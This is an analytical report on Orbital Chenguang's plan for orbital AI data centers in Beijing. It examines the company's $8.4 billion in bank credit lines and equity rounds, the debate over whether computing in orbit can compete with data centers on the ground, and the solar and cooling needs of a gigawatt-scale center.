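Beijing also supports a project separate from Orbital Chenguang's, the Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center, which the city opened on 29 June 2026. A different city department, the Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, approved the center, and a different company, Beijing Tiansuan Xinglian Technology, operates it.

The center is meant to connect companies along the supply chain, from chips designed for space to cloud software that links satellites with the ground. It has a 30-member expert committee, 12 of whom belong to China's two national academies of science and engineering, and an alliance with 108 prospective members, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Space Computing Innovation Center Unveiled* (2026). The center also opened with a trial version of a platform on which companies can test their software and equipment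 in orbit. Chenguang-1 now offers a similar service.

A third body with an even more confusing name, the Beijing Space Intelligence Computing Research Institute, is in Yizhuang, the development zone in southern Beijing that also contains Rocket Street. Its founders include the display maker BOE, the rocket company Landspace and the satellite maker GalaxySpace, and it plans to launch its first experimental satellite before 2028, according to cislunarspace.cn's *Beijing Space Intelligence Computing Research Institute Registered in Beijing Yizhuang* (2026). GalaxySpace is also a member of the Innovation Center.

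Of the three, only the Astro-future Institute and its company have published a plan for a gigawatt, and they have a satellite in orbit. But the city is also paying attention to other organizations. Cai Yongxiang, a division head at the science commission, counted 39 satellites in orbit, including Chenguang-1, that carry AI computing and that Beijing organizations operate or helped to develop.

### A startup or an arm of the city

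A city-backed institute created Orbital Chenguang and still controls it, and the two have the same head. City officials announced the company's plan before most people had heard of the company, and four Beijing investment funds bought shares in May 2026. According to Semafor, SpaceNews saw the company's financing as an example of China's strategy of putting state capital into private industry. That fairly describes the banks' role but not the company's origins, since Orbital Chenguang did not start as an independent business.

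Orbital Chenguang is a limited company with private shareholders, not simply a city department, and it plans to fund its growth by selling shares and borrowing. Neither 上海证券报 nor China in Space mentions a city guarantee for its debts. Beijing has also spread its support over several projects, which suggests that it cares more about building the industry than about which company leads it.

Orbital Chenguang is in effect the commercial vehicle of a city-backed research institute. Its research is fairly secure because it has a parent institute, a city laboratory and a place in the city's planning until 2030. A startup that depended on private investors alone might not survive a failed satellite or a few years' delay.

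The 140 million yuan from Lenovo and the city can pay for test satellites, but it is about one twelve-hundredth of what Forethought estimates the computing hardware for a single one-gigawatt center would cost, not counting rockets or solar panels. To build anything close to a gigawatt, the company would need money from banks, customers or the national government.

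## The $8.4 billion in bank credit and what it could pay for

On 20 April 2026, three months before its test satellite flew, Orbital Chenguang announced that eight investors had bought shares in what it called a Pre-A1 round, for an undisclosed sum. It also announced that it had arranged 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) of credit with twelve banks. That is more than 400 times the 140 million yuan that Lenovo and the city are known to have put into its parent institute.

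The 57.7 billion yuan ($8.4 billion) includes both strategic credit agreements (战略授信协议) that the company has signed with banks and letters of intent (授信意向函) that it has received from them, according to 上海证券报. ChinaVenture's *轨道辰光近日完成新一轮融资* (2026) has almost the same wording, which suggests that the wording comes from the company. Neither account gives the split, so the letters of intent could make up a small part of the total or most of it. Much of the English coverage treated the credit as settled. Semafor called it "financing commitments", and Jones (2026), in *China backs orbital data center startup with $8.4 billion in credit lines*, wrote of "extensive credit backing".

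China in Space lists 12 banks. Three are among China's six big state-owned commercial banks: Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of Communications. Seven are smaller national banks: Shanghai Pudong Development Bank (SPDB), CITIC, China Merchants, Minsheng, Industrial Bank, Huaxia and Everbright. The other two are the Bank of Beijing and the Bank of Hangzhou. The credit averages 4.8 billion yuan per bank, but the individual amounts are not public.

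### From a letter of intent to a loan

The Chinese word for a credit line, 授信, means granting credit. A bank studies a customer and sets a limit on how much it is willing to have at risk with that customer at any one time. This limit usually covers guarantees and other services as well as loans. The customer owes interest only on what it borrows.

In a letter of intent, which comes early in this process, the bank says it is willing to consider financing the company, normally subject to its credit committee's approval. A strategic credit agreement goes further because both sides sign it and it caps the total credit. But it usually leaves the interest rate, collateral and purpose of each loan to later contracts.

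To borrow, the company has to bring the bank a specific project, such as ten satellites with a manufacturer's quote and a launch contract. Credit officers then check the permits, the technology, the company's accounts and the likely income. If they approve, the bank and the company sign a loan contract that sets the amount, the interest rate, the repayment dates and the conditions for each payout. For large purchases, Chinese banks generally pay the supplier directly so that the borrower can't spend the money on something else. A bank can also stop payouts if the borrower misses a milestone or runs into financial trouble.

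The sum tends to shrink before a company signs financing contracts. For every 100 yuan of credit that Xingyun Technology, a company listed in Shenzhen, and its subsidiaries had applied for, lenders had approved about 57 and the companies had signed contracts for about 29, according to an automatic summary of Xingyun's *Announcement on Progress of Company and Subsidiaries' Applications for Credit Lines*. Xingyun is an ordinary listed company, so its ratios don't predict Orbital Chenguang's. But its figures start from formal applications, and a letter of intent can come before that stage.

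In March 2026, the Hainan branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) set up a team to write a guide for lending to space companies, according to Xinhua's *金融“燃料”助飞商业航天* (2026). The guide has eight criteria, including technical strength, who the shareholders are and the market outlook, and covers 11 kinds of legal requirement, such as launch permits and the registration of orbits and radio frequencies. With this guide, the branch approved nearly 3 billion yuan of loans around the Wenchang launch site, for launch pads, a satellite factory, a fuel supplier and a rocket support center. All of these are on the ground, where a bank can inspect them and, if necessary, sell them.

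Orbital Chenguang's 57.7 billion yuan in bank credit is about 19 times what that branch approved for the whole cluster. ICBC isn't one of the twelve banks, which each have their own rules, but they also have to judge a borrower with no profits and unusual assets.

The terms of the company's agreements, including how long they last and what security the banks want, are not public. No report has described the company drawing a loan. The June reports in 上海证券报 and ChinaVenture mention only the agreements and letters. An unlisted company doesn't have to publish its borrowing, so a small loan could easily have gone unreported. A loan of several billion yuan is less likely to have gone unreported, because the company has publicized its letters of intent.

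### The "Space String" credit

A second Chinese computing constellation got a similar deal five months later. In September 2026, the companies Diweier (地卫二) and Dongfang Xinglian (东方星链) announced "Space String" (太空之弦), a plan for more than a thousand computing satellites. Agricultural Bank of China and ICBC signed strategic credit agreements with them for 5 billion yuan each, 10 billion in all, as Hu Shujuan (2026) reported in *两大银行百亿元“陪跑”，助力企业将超千颗计算卫星送上天*.

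These agreements include a first tranche, while none has been made public for Orbital Chenguang's. Each bank set aside 500 million yuan, 1 billion in total, for building the constellation and its supporting facilities. Hu reported the tranche on the day of the signing, so his report does not mean the money had been paid out. Still, the tranche is a tenth of the headline figure, which gives an idea of what two large banks consider a reasonable first step.

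The borrowers also had more of a track record. Dongfang Xinglian has several satellites in orbit, Diweier has delivered satellites and ground systems to customers abroad, and the two do business in more than 40 countries and regions. For the next two or three years, they plan to add computing power to ordinary Earth-observation satellites, the easier "space data" business. Song Bingchen, a co-founder of Dongfang Xinglian, hopes to prove the technology by 2030.

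The amounts per bank are similar. Space String has 5 billion yuan from each of its two banks, and Orbital Chenguang has an average of 4.8 billion from each of its twelve. The two plans differ greatly in size and design, so the figures would probably differ more if the banks had worked out what each project needs. They look more like a customary amount for a strategic agreement with a favored space company, and Orbital Chenguang's total is so large mainly because it has twelve such agreements.

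A first tranche of 10% of the 57.7 billion yuan would be about 5.8 billion. The 10% is only an illustration, because none of the twelve banks has announced a first tranche.

### Why lenders want shareholders first

A bank earns only interest if a borrower succeeds, but it can lose the whole loan if the borrower fails. If it lends for one year at 3 percent and recovers nothing from failed borrowers, it loses money when more than about 3 in 100 fail, even before it pays its depositors and staff. A shareholder can lose everything on nine startups out of ten and still do well if the tenth grows twentyfold. Shareholders' money therefore suits a company that is still testing whether its product works, and bank loans suit it once it is selling that product.

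Equity also protects the lender directly. When a company fails, its creditors get paid before its shareholders, so losses fall on equity before they reach the bank. Rocket companies need a lot of equity because their losses can be large. Wang Jinghan's *商业航天企业竞逐行业第一股* (2026) reports that LandSpace, a leading private rocket company, had revenue of 52 million yuan in 2025 and a net loss of 1.71 billion. Its losses over three years came to almost 3.8 billion yuan. SPDB, one of Orbital Chenguang's twelve banks, lends to LandSpace for research, according to JRJ's *民营火箭规模化组网两发连捷 浦发银行助力商业航天逐梦苍穹* (2026), but LandSpace had investors who could bear such losses.

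Satellites make poor collateral as well. A bank can sell a bankrupt customer's factory, but only a company that can operate a satellite would want to buy one in orbit, and the AI cards on board lose value every year. It is also unclear whether Orbital Chenguang or the institute owns Chenguang-1.

Some banks make up for a lack of collateral by lending to companies that reputable investors have backed. China Zheshang Bank's Shenzhen branch gives Mofang Satellite (魔方卫星), which has made 37 small satellites, an unsecured credit limit partly because reputable funds hold its shares. The branch also considers the founders' careers and the maturity of the technology, according to Zhu Lin and Yu Xin (2026), in *深耕商业航天*. In Tianjin, a company that locates radio transmitters from orbit had raised tens of millions of yuan from several funds since 2025, and Bohai Bank then lent to it, according to JRJ's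 *渤海银行普惠投贷联动 助力商业航天向新而行* (2026). Three of the company's satellites reached orbit in September 2026.

Another method is to let the bank share in any future gains. Industrial Bank, also among the twelve, made a seven-year loan without collateral for a satellite owned by Jiangsu Yinglong Satellite and took warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at an agreed price. The seven years cover manufacture, launch and the time the satellite needs to earn a steady income, according to Qingdao News's *逐梦苍穹，兴业银行以金融新动能激活高质量发展“空天引擎”* (2026).

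These accounts are publicity for the banks and leave out bad loans and rejected applications. They show that Chinese banks will finance satellites, but the loans whose amounts they give are far smaller than Orbital Chenguang's headline figure of $8.4 billion. The Xiaoxiang Morning Herald's *兴业银行长沙分行：为湖南逐梦空天护航* (2026) reports that Industrial Bank's Changsha branch had provided a little over 1.5 billion yuan to more than 40 aerospace and satellite-navigation companies by the end of July 2026, an average of less than 40 million yuan each. One of them, a maker of the spinning wheels that turn satellites, received 10 million yuan without collateral.

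Chinese rules generally require the owner of a large fixed-asset project to cover at least a fifth of the cost with its own capital. If the banks treated the satellites the same way, Orbital Chenguang would need about 14.4 billion yuan of equity before it could borrow the full 57.7 billion. China's commercial space companies together disclosed 12.8 billion yuan of new funding from 79 deals in the first half of 2026, according to CVSource data reported by Wang Jinghan.

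### Three rounds in three months

The company has begun to build that cushion. It announced an equity round every month from April to June 2026, and the June round seems to be its latest.

| Announced | Investors |
|---|---|
| April | Haisong Capital, CSC Investment (中信建投投资), Cathay Capital, Inno Angel Fund, Anhui Xinhua Group, Zhike Industrial Investment, Kunlun Capital, Lizhe Fund |
| May | Beijing's investment funds for artificial intelligence and for commercial space and the low-altitude economy, the venture fund of Capital Science and Technology Development Group, and Zhongguancun Science City's fund for commercializing research |
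| June | Baidu Ventures, Gongrong Shunxi (工融顺禧), Jianxin Beijing (建信北京), Guoke Investment, Addor Capital, Huaqiang Capital, Feitu Ventures and possibly others |

Most of the April investors are venture funds and corporate investors. The May investors are all funds connected to the Beijing government, so the city now supports the company as a shareholder as well as through the institute. The June round added the venture arm of Baidu, a search and AI company that could one day buy computing in orbit.

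Judging by their names, two of the June investors are linked to two of China's biggest banks, Gongrong Shunxi to ICBC and Jianxin Beijing to China Construction Bank. Neither bank is among the twelve lenders. Chinese banks can't normally buy shares in a startup directly, but their investment subsidiaries can. Such subsidiaries now regularly invest in the industry. They were the main buyers when the rocket company iSpace (星际荣耀) raised nearly 1 billion yuan in the summer of 2026, according to Wang Jinghan.

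None of the reports gives the size of the three rounds. 上海证券报 described their pace and amounts as rare for the industry but gave only the amount of the bank credit. Other companies' rounds offer a rough idea. Excluding 12 late-stage deals, the other 67 in the figures for the first half of 2026 averaged about 69 million yuan. Orbital Chenguang may have raised more than that because space computing is fashionable. Beijing Zhongke Tiansuan, which wants to have 10,000 Chinese graphics processors in orbit by 2030, raised "hundreds of millions of yuan" in a single early round, according to Caixin's *Chinese Data-Centers-in-Space Firm Raises Fresh Funds* (2026).

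Three rounds of a few hundred million yuan each would raise roughly 1 billion yuan. That would pay for several years of research and some more test satellites, but it is less than a tenth of the equity needed to back the full credit.

Yuanxin, the Shanghai company building the Qianfan internet constellation, is trying to raise between 5 and 15 billion yuan in equity from no more than three new investors, according to China Money Network's *Yuanxin Satellite Initiates New Round of Large Financing* (2026). At the top of that range, Yuanxin would have just about enough equity to support a credit like Orbital Chenguang's. Qianfan also passed 200 satellites in early July, whereas Orbital Chenguang had none in orbit when it sold its shares.

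### What the company would spend it on

Orbital Chenguang has given only general purposes for its money, and no press account of the announcement contains a budget. China in Space reports that the capital from the April round will finance key technologies and help set up services. Chen Liguang of Haisong Capital, one of the investors, promised to support "technological iteration, in-orbit validation, and large-scale commercial deployment". Any space company goes through these stages, and Chen's statement gives no amount or date for any of them. Both statements are about the equity, not the bank credit. Yuanxin's stated purposes are almost as broad: building satellites, research, finding customers and daily operations.

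By a rough estimate, the credit could cover the first constellation, a small one planned to reach 200 kilowatts by the end of 2027. The developers had finished Chenguang-1 before the company announced any of the three rounds, so the 140 million yuan from Lenovo and the city probably paid for much of it. Even if the satellite took all of that money, 40 copies would cost 5.6 billion yuan, about a tenth of the credit. Copies normally cost much less than a first satellite, so the real figure should be lower, unless the consortium's members paid for a large share of Chenguang-1 themselves.

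The second constellation would take a much bigger share of the credit. Forethought assumes that computing hardware costs $25.6 billion per gigawatt, so the cards for 80 megawatts would cost about 14 billion yuan. That would leave about 44 billion yuan of the full credit for the rest of the satellites and the launches. At the same price, the computing hardware for a gigawatt would cost three times the full credit, before launches.

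Strategic credit agreements usually run for a few years, after which the bank reviews the customer again, so an agreement from 2026 is unlikely to pay for the mass production planned for 2031 to 2035. If the banks do lend, the money will most likely go into the first two constellations, and the company will have to arrange new financing for the large centers based on what those two earn.

If Orbital Chenguang borrowed all 57.7 billion yuan for seven years at 3 percent and repaid it in equal installments, it would owe about 9.3 billion yuan a year. That is about 13 times the 2025 revenue of Guoxing Aerospace, which owns the largest computing constellation in orbit. Guoxing's draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing (2026) reports total revenue of 703 million yuan for that year, mostly from satellites and related services, and a gross profit of 143 million. No company has yet shown that customers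 will pay billions of yuan a year for computing in space, so no careful bank would let Orbital Chenguang draw the full amount soon.

### What the banks have signaled

TechRepublic's *China Startup Secures $8.4B in Credit Lines for Orbital Data Center Push* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't use the money right away, but still calls the credit "a strong vote of confidence". There is a good case for that view, because the central government owns or influences many of China's large banks, and they pay close attention to what it wants built. When Industrial Bank explains its lending to commercial space companies, it begins with the 15th Five-Year Plan, the first to include the goal of making China a major space power. Caixin's *Chinese Lenders Chase Commercial-Space Boom* (2026) reports that by July 2026, lenders in general were increasing their credit to these companies.

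In such a system, a signed agreement can turn into loans quickly once officials decide that a project matters. Twelve banks have already opened a file on Orbital Chenguang, so it wouldn't have to start from nothing. Until then, the agreements may make a supplier of solar cells more willing to expand its factory for the company, and investors less worried that the company will run out of money between rounds. The two equity rounds that followed within about two months are consistent with this, although the investors could have decided to buy before April.

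A skeptic would answer that the banks risked almost nothing by signing, because they can still refuse every loan. Signing also helps them build a relationship with a company that has just raised money and needs somewhere to deposit it. If the company goes public, as more than ten Chinese space companies are preparing to do, its banks can hope for more business. They can also show the authorities that they support a strategic industry.

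The limits for more established companies make the skeptical view more convincing. SPDB, which has worked with Yuanxin since 2020, has given it a credit limit of several billion yuan, and Yuanxin's constellation had 256 satellites in orbit in September 2026. Industrial Bank's Shanghai branch had a limit of 10 billion yuan for the group that develops China's large passenger aircraft. Orbital Chenguang's average of 4.8 billion yuan per bank is in the same range as Yuanxin's limit and about half the aircraft maker's. Orbital Chenguang has no revenue and no satellite in orbit, so its twelve banks are unlikely to have judged it nearly as safe a borrower as these companies. They probably haven't yet made the checks they make before a loan.

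The credit is therefore good evidence that the banks consider the project politically favored, but only weak evidence that they expect it to make money. The June share purchase by the two bank-linked funds was surely much smaller, but it may be a better sign of confidence because those investors put up money they can lose.

Orbital Chenguang is in a stronger position to ask for a first loan than it was in April, because a bank can now check how its hardware performs in orbit. Chenguang-1 has completed its planned tests and moved to experimental service, as TMTPost's *太空数据中心在轨技术试验平台上线* (2026) reported on 28 November. If the company still intends to have 200 kilowatts in orbit by the end of 2027, it will have to order most of the satellites in the coming months, and its shareholders or one of the twelve banks will have to pay for them.

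## The case for the plan and the case against it

Before paying for Orbital Chenguang's next satellites, a bank or investor has to decide whether large-scale computing belongs in orbit. Engineers disagree about this, even those who build computing satellites. Zhang Shancong, Elon Musk and others want to move large data centers into space. Many researchers would put computers on satellites to process satellite data and leave most other computing on the ground. Several analysts expect a data center in orbit to cost more than one on Earth for many years. Some people hold both of the last two views.

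### Limits on the ground

Zhang argues that data centers on Earth are running into limits on land, electricity and air cooling. Cheng Bin of Tsinghua University said in the Beijing Daily that data centers compete with people for land and water.

The forecasts support the point about electricity. China's data centers used 18 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology expects their use to rise from 196 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025 to between 500 and 700 billion in 2030, according to Yang Jie (2026), in *人工智能与太空算力双向奔赴*. Average demand would grow by 35 to 58 gigawatts in those five years. One gigawatt in orbit would meet only 2 or 3 percent of that growth, so it would do little to relieve power demand on the ground unless the company or its rivals built dozens of such centers.

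The argument is stronger when it concerns time. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, writes that the United States could often generate enough energy over a year, but new sites wait for grid connections, power lines and equipment. Turyshev doubts that orbit is a good answer, but these delays support Zhang's case because a satellite generates its own power and needs no grid connection. A company facing a five-year wait on the ground might pay much more for computing it could have in two. Forethought adds that orbital data centers currently avoid some of the permits that a site on Earth needs.

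This may apply only partly to China. Liu Jingjing is chief executive of Dongfang Tiansuan (东方天算), which leads Shanghai's own gigawatt project, so Liu has good reason to agree with Zhang. But Hu Shujuan (2026) reported in *上海要把吉瓦级算力搬上太空，“明珠星座”瞄准近地轨道算力网* that Liu said the United States is in a hurry because it is short of power, while China's ground facilities can still meet the needs of AI. Liu said Shanghai's motive is mainly strategic.

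One strategic reason for the plan is that orbital computers could keep essential AI services running if an emergency knocked out computers on the ground. Liu described this use to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) for *“明珠星座计划”* (2026). Another is that good orbits and radio frequencies are limited, and countries are hurrying to claim them. Zhao Ce, an official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, told the People's Daily that computing in space has become a key field of technological rivalry between great powers. Both reasons could hold even if computing in orbit cost more than on the ground, but they don't explain why China would need a full gigawatt there.

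Beijing's officials also hope to build an industry that combines reusable rockets, space data centers and satellite data. Frequent flights to supply the data centers would lower the price of each launch, which would let operators put up more satellites and sell more data. Each business would help the others grow, but none can grow much while launches are expensive, so the city has to support all three at once and wait for launch prices to fall.

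### The claim that orbit will be cheaper

Some supporters go further and expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on Earth. In October 2025, Musk expected space to become the cheapest place for AI computing within two or three years. "You're power constrained on Earth," he said in March 2026, according to NPR's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). "Space has the advantage that it's always sunny." *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) quotes his calculation that a ton of satellite should provide 100 kilowatts of computing, so launching a million tons a year would add 100 gigawatts a year.

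Xie Hongjun, a vice president of the rocket company iSpace, gives a longer timeline. He told Liu Yihe that building computing capacity in orbit could become cheaper than building it on the ground within five years, once reusable rockets fly regularly. After that, savings on energy and cooling would widen the gap. Musk and Xie both sell launches, and iSpace set up a space-computing subsidiary in March 2026. They know more about rocket costs than most of their critics, but they also gain if customers believe them.

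### Who else is making the bet

Orbital Chenguang's goal of one gigawatt is neither the largest nor the earliest.

| Project | Planned size | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 1 million satellites, 120 gigawatts | No completion date |
| Starcloud | 5 gigawatts | About 2030 |
| Google's Suncatcher | Clusters of 81 satellites | Trial launches in 2027 |
| Guoxing Aerospace (ADA Space) | 2,800 satellites | 1,000 by 2030, the rest by 2035 |
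| Zhongke Tiansuan (Comospace) | 10,000 processors, over 100 megawatts | Processors by 2030 |
| Shanghai's "Pearl" (明珠) constellation | 1 gigawatt | Global network by 2030, no date for the gigawatt |

SpaceX's figures come from Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), and Guoxing's come from Xinhua's *China's Chengdu forges space computing hub amid national orbital push* (2026). Yang and Wang reported Starcloud's target and Google's launch date, and Caixin reported the Zhongke Tiansuan plan. The Pearl timetable comes from Jiang Qingling's *打造吉瓦级天基计算星座，“明珠星座计划”正式启动* (2026).

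These projects differ widely in design. SpaceX's numbers work out to 120 kilowatts per satellite, about 20 times the power of Chenguang-1. Google would fly its 81 satellites in a flat formation with a radius of only about a kilometer, because the capacity of a laser link falls with the square of the distance. Starcloud envisions a structure covering tens of square kilometers, which is closer to Orbital Chenguang's idea of a few huge centers. In 中国之声's explainer, Zheng Wen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences imagines a similar spacecraft, 4 kilometers long and wide, that would produce about 6 gigawatts if covered in good solar panels.

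Zhongke Tiansuan's plan would give each of its 10,000 processors 10 kilowatts, roughly ten times what a powerful chip draws, so the solar array is probably meant for a later stage with many more chips.

The two large Chinese constellations also overlap, so adding up the announced plans would count some hardware twice. On 14 October 2026, Guoxing launched eight satellites into a dawn-dusk orbit, six of which carry computers that Dongfang Tiansuan built, according to 上海科技's *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (2026). One of the eight is the Pearl project's first test satellite.

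The long list of companies with similar plans shows that Orbital Chenguang's idea is not eccentric. It is weaker evidence that the idea will be profitable, because most of these plans depend on the same large fall in launch prices and will fail together if prices don't fall that far.

### Computers for satellite data

Wang Jian, the director of Zhejiang Lab, has a more modest aim for the lab's Three-Body constellation. He told the Guangming Daily (光明日报) for *太空互联网离我们还有多远？* (2026) that it should let satellites do "the sky's business in the sky". In *Seizing Strategic High Ground of Space Computing Power*, Chen Yan, Song Wenbin and Zhang Ping (2026) reject the larger ambition, writing that the core value of computing in space does not lie in replacing data centers on the ground. They would use it in regions without networks, for data that satellites can't send down, and for urgent decisions.

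The case for the plan rests on how little time satellites have to send data to the ground. An Earth-observation satellite in low orbit typically gets four to eight contacts a day, each lasting 5 to 10 minutes, according to Zhao Kuibo, a deputy general manager of the company Jiusheng Satellite (九盛卫星), in Yang Jie's *从“天数地算”到“天数天算”* (2025). That adds up to 20 to 80 minutes a day. One satellite's daily data can take almost two hours to send even over a very fast laser link. Even in 80 minutes, a radio link of 2 gigabits per second would deliver only a little over 1 percent of it.

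Satellites can send more useful data over the same link if they process it on board first. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth at any time, so a satellite that deletes its cloudy images can send down roughly three times as many useful ones. If the user only needs an answer, such as the location of a forest fire, sending that instead of the images saves far more bandwidth.

Turyshev measures the saving by communication intensity, the number of bits that cross between space and ground for each joule the computers use. If onboard processing shrinks the data by a factor *g*, the intensity falls by the same factor, and one ground station can serve *g* times as much computing. This saving doesn't apply to work sent up from the ground.

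Onboard computing also avoids delays that can make a flood warning useless. Chen Yan and colleagues note that if a satellite can't send its pictures down and get instructions back within one pass, the next chance may be tens of minutes or several hours away.

Turyshev sees a second good use for computers in orbit, on satellites that relay communications. These satellites already have antennas, ground stations and operators, so a computer that manages traffic or stores popular files adds only a little to the cost. For both uses, the comparison with a data center on Earth matters little, because the operator is deciding whether the extra mass and power would make the satellite's main job more valuable.

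This argument strongly supports putting computers in orbit, but it does little to justify a gigawatt of computing power there. EHangzhou cites a forecast of more than 3,000 remote-sensing satellites by 2032, and Chen Yan and colleagues expect 2,300. If 3,000 satellites each had a computer that drew as much power as all of Chenguang-1, the computers would need 18 megawatts in total, less than 2 percent of a gigawatt.

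Worldwide sales of satellite data services should reach about $12.3 billion a year by 2032, according to Yang Jie's 2025 article. That is less than half of the $25.6 billion that Forethought estimates the computing hardware for one gigawatt would cost.

Even in this smaller market, most present uses, such as disaster prevention and ocean monitoring, depend on governments and public bodies to pay, Ding Botao of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences told Liu. Ding considers finding frequent, valuable commercial uses harder than developing the technology. Liu Yaoqi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, offered one example of a commercial use at a conference in 2026, predicting that in 10 or 20 years a fisherman will use an app to ask a satellite where the tuna are, and the app's developer may take a 10 percent fee.

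People who hold this view have little reason to object to Orbital Chenguang's first constellation, which is meant to process satellite data. They object to the stage planned for 2028, when the company wants to start serving users on the ground.

### Why critics expect a loss

The most careful economic objection is also Turyshev's. An orbital data center can compete for users on the ground only if

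(*L* + *B*) × *m* + link + operations ≤ ground infrastructure,

where *L* is the launch price per kilogram, *B* is the cost of building a kilogram of spacecraft, and *m* is the number of kilograms needed for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. The other terms are costs per kilowatt. The chips don't appear because both sides have to buy them.

Turyshev estimates *m* at 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt and uses 40 as a round value. The power, cooling and buildings of an AI data center on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, matching that cost leaves $250 to $1,000 per kilogram for building and launching the spacecraft, while launch alone on SpaceX's Falcon 9 costs about $3,360 per kilogram. Even satellites that met this limit would also have to stay busy, last long enough and work with little data traffic to the ground. Turyshev thinks a few jobs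 might qualify, such as rendering films or running large sets of simulations.

The result depends heavily on *m*. Musk's figure of 100 kilowatts per ton equals only 10 kilograms per kilowatt, which would raise the allowance to between $1,000 and $4,000 per kilogram. Much of the disagreement between the two is therefore about how light a spacecraft can be for its power, which engineers can settle by measurement.

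In a later paper, Turyshev calculated that computing in orbit would still cost 19 to 29 percent more than computing on the ground even if launches fell to $100 per kilogram, according to *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?* (Tomaswick, 2026). Customers who couldn't get power on Earth might pay that premium, but fewer would have to in China, where Liu Jingjing says there is still enough computing on the ground.

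Kees van Berkel, of the Technical University of Eindhoven, is less concerned about launch costs than about the network needed to train a large model. Using Musk's figure for mass and a launch price of $200 per kilogram, van Berkel estimates that launching a gigawatt of computing would cost $2 billion, a small addition to the $35 to $60 billion that a ground site costs. On the ground, layers of switches connect racks of chips so that any half of the racks can send data to the other half at full speed. Satellites would instead pass data to their nearest neighbors by laser.

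Van Berkel compares 8,000 satellites with 8,000 racks. A flat grid of satellites has the equivalent of about 89 links between its two halves, and a cube-shaped formation has 400. The racks have 4,000 even if each uses only one link, and in practice each uses many. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the satellites' disadvantage, since programmers can arrange the work so that most data travels only between neighbors. Still, van Berkel concludes that orbit may suit answering users' requests but is unlikely to compete in training the largest models. The docking that Orbital Chenguang plans would largely avoid this problem.

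Chinese critics stress how far China is behind the United States. Xie Ying (2026), in *SpaceX太空算力路线难复刻 中国需走通导遥算一体化路径*, argues that Musk's plan depends on reusable rockets, a mature supply of satellite chips, and a network of more than 12,000 Starlink satellites. China has none of these at a comparable scale, and Xie estimates that its rockets are at least five years behind. Xie argues that copying the American plan would waste enormous resources, and that China should instead add small computers to the satellites it is already launching and keep its core computing on the ground.

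A five-year lag behind SpaceX wouldn't by itself rule out Orbital Chenguang's timetable, because China would reach SpaceX's present position in about 2031, when Orbital Chenguang wants to start mass production. But Falcon 9's present price is well above the limit in Turyshev's test, so matching that price wouldn't be enough.

Other Chinese-speaking engineers are cautious but not opposed. Wen Yonggang, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, is developing lightweight radiators and ways for AI models to tolerate radiation errors. Yicai's *让算力在太空跑起来？天基算力从科幻到现实还需闯三关* (2026), which reports on his work, sums up the difficulty as "sunlight is free, cooling is expensive". The three hurdles it describes are heat, radiation and making the whole system work together. A new chip may be faster on paper but do less work in orbit because it keeps overheating and slowing down. The article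 concludes that developers still have to work out a system's lifetime cost, including launch and maintenance.

People at two of the Pearl project's 27 partners have also expressed doubts. Hu Haiying, who heads the Chinese Academy of Sciences' microsatellite institute, told the project's launch event that engineers haven't yet settled on a technical approach. Dong Chaofeng of the chipmaker Biren saw no point in trying to run a trillion-parameter model in orbit within three years, and would wait for reusable rockets, laser links and power systems to mature.

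Zhang could reply that a plan for 2035 shouldn't be judged by the prices and hardware of 2026. That is a fair answer for the large centers planned for the 2030s, but a weaker one for the goal of matching ground costs by 2030, which leaves about four years to solve problems that the project's competitors consider unsolved.

### What would settle the dispute

The disagreement comes down to three questions that measurements could answer.

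1. Can a large satellite run its computers at full power without overheating? A convincing test would be a module of about 100 kilowatts that ran its chips at full load for a year, including the months when it passes through the Earth's shadow. The operator would have to publish the power output, the chip temperatures and how often the chips slowed down. Chenguang-1 can test the materials, but it is too small to show what happens when docked modules shade and warm each other.

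2. What does each kilowatt of computing weigh, and what does it cost to launch? If a finished module weighs about 10 kilograms per kilowatt, Musk's calculation becomes plausible. If it weighs 40 or more, the launch price has to fall much further. The second figure should come from a signed contract with a Chinese rocket company, since targets for future rockets prove little. Anyone can then put both numbers into Turyshev's formula, using the cost of a new data center in China and allowing for the wait for power.

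3. Will the computers keep working, and will anyone pay for what they do? Deepak Sachdeva, whom organizers of a September 2026 conference introduced as chief information officer of the US Air Force, said of failures in orbit that "you cannot just walk to a place and then fix it", according to China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026). Sachdeva nonetheless expected the technology to be ready for demanding use in 12 to 18 months. The useful figures are the share of cards still working after three and five years, and the income from customers who renew without a subsidy. If nearly all that income comes from processing satellite data, Wang Jian's camp is right about what orbit is for. Zhang's case needs customers on the ground who could have rented the same computing on Earth and chose orbit anyway.

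## Whether a gigawatt can be powered and cooled in orbit

A one-gigawatt center in orbit would need about 5 to 10 square kilometers of solar panels and 1 to 2 square kilometers of radiators. Nobody has flown anything close to that size, but the areas follow from well-tested physics, and people who disagree about the value of such a center arrive at similar figures. Two problems get worse with size. A single large center loses all its sunlight at once when it enters Earth's shadow, and it is harder to give its radiators a clear view of the sky.

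### Square kilometers of solar panels

Above the atmosphere, a surface facing the sun receives 1,361 watts per square meter. Good satellite cells turn about 30 percent of that into electricity, or about 408 watts. A gigawatt therefore requires at least 2.45 square kilometers of cells, equal to a square almost 1.6 kilometers on a side.

That figure leaves out every loss. Turyshev accounts for them in a design for one megawatt of computing. The design assumes 300 watts per square meter of panel, because cells run warm and don't fill the whole surface. The panels have to supply 25 percent more power than the computers use, for pumps, converters, radios and steering. Wiring and voltage regulation lose 8 percent, recharging batteries takes about 6 percent, and the panels lose 15 percent of their output by the end of their life. The design therefore needs 5,640 square meters of panel for each megawatt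 that reaches the computers, which scales to 5.6 square kilometers for a gigawatt.

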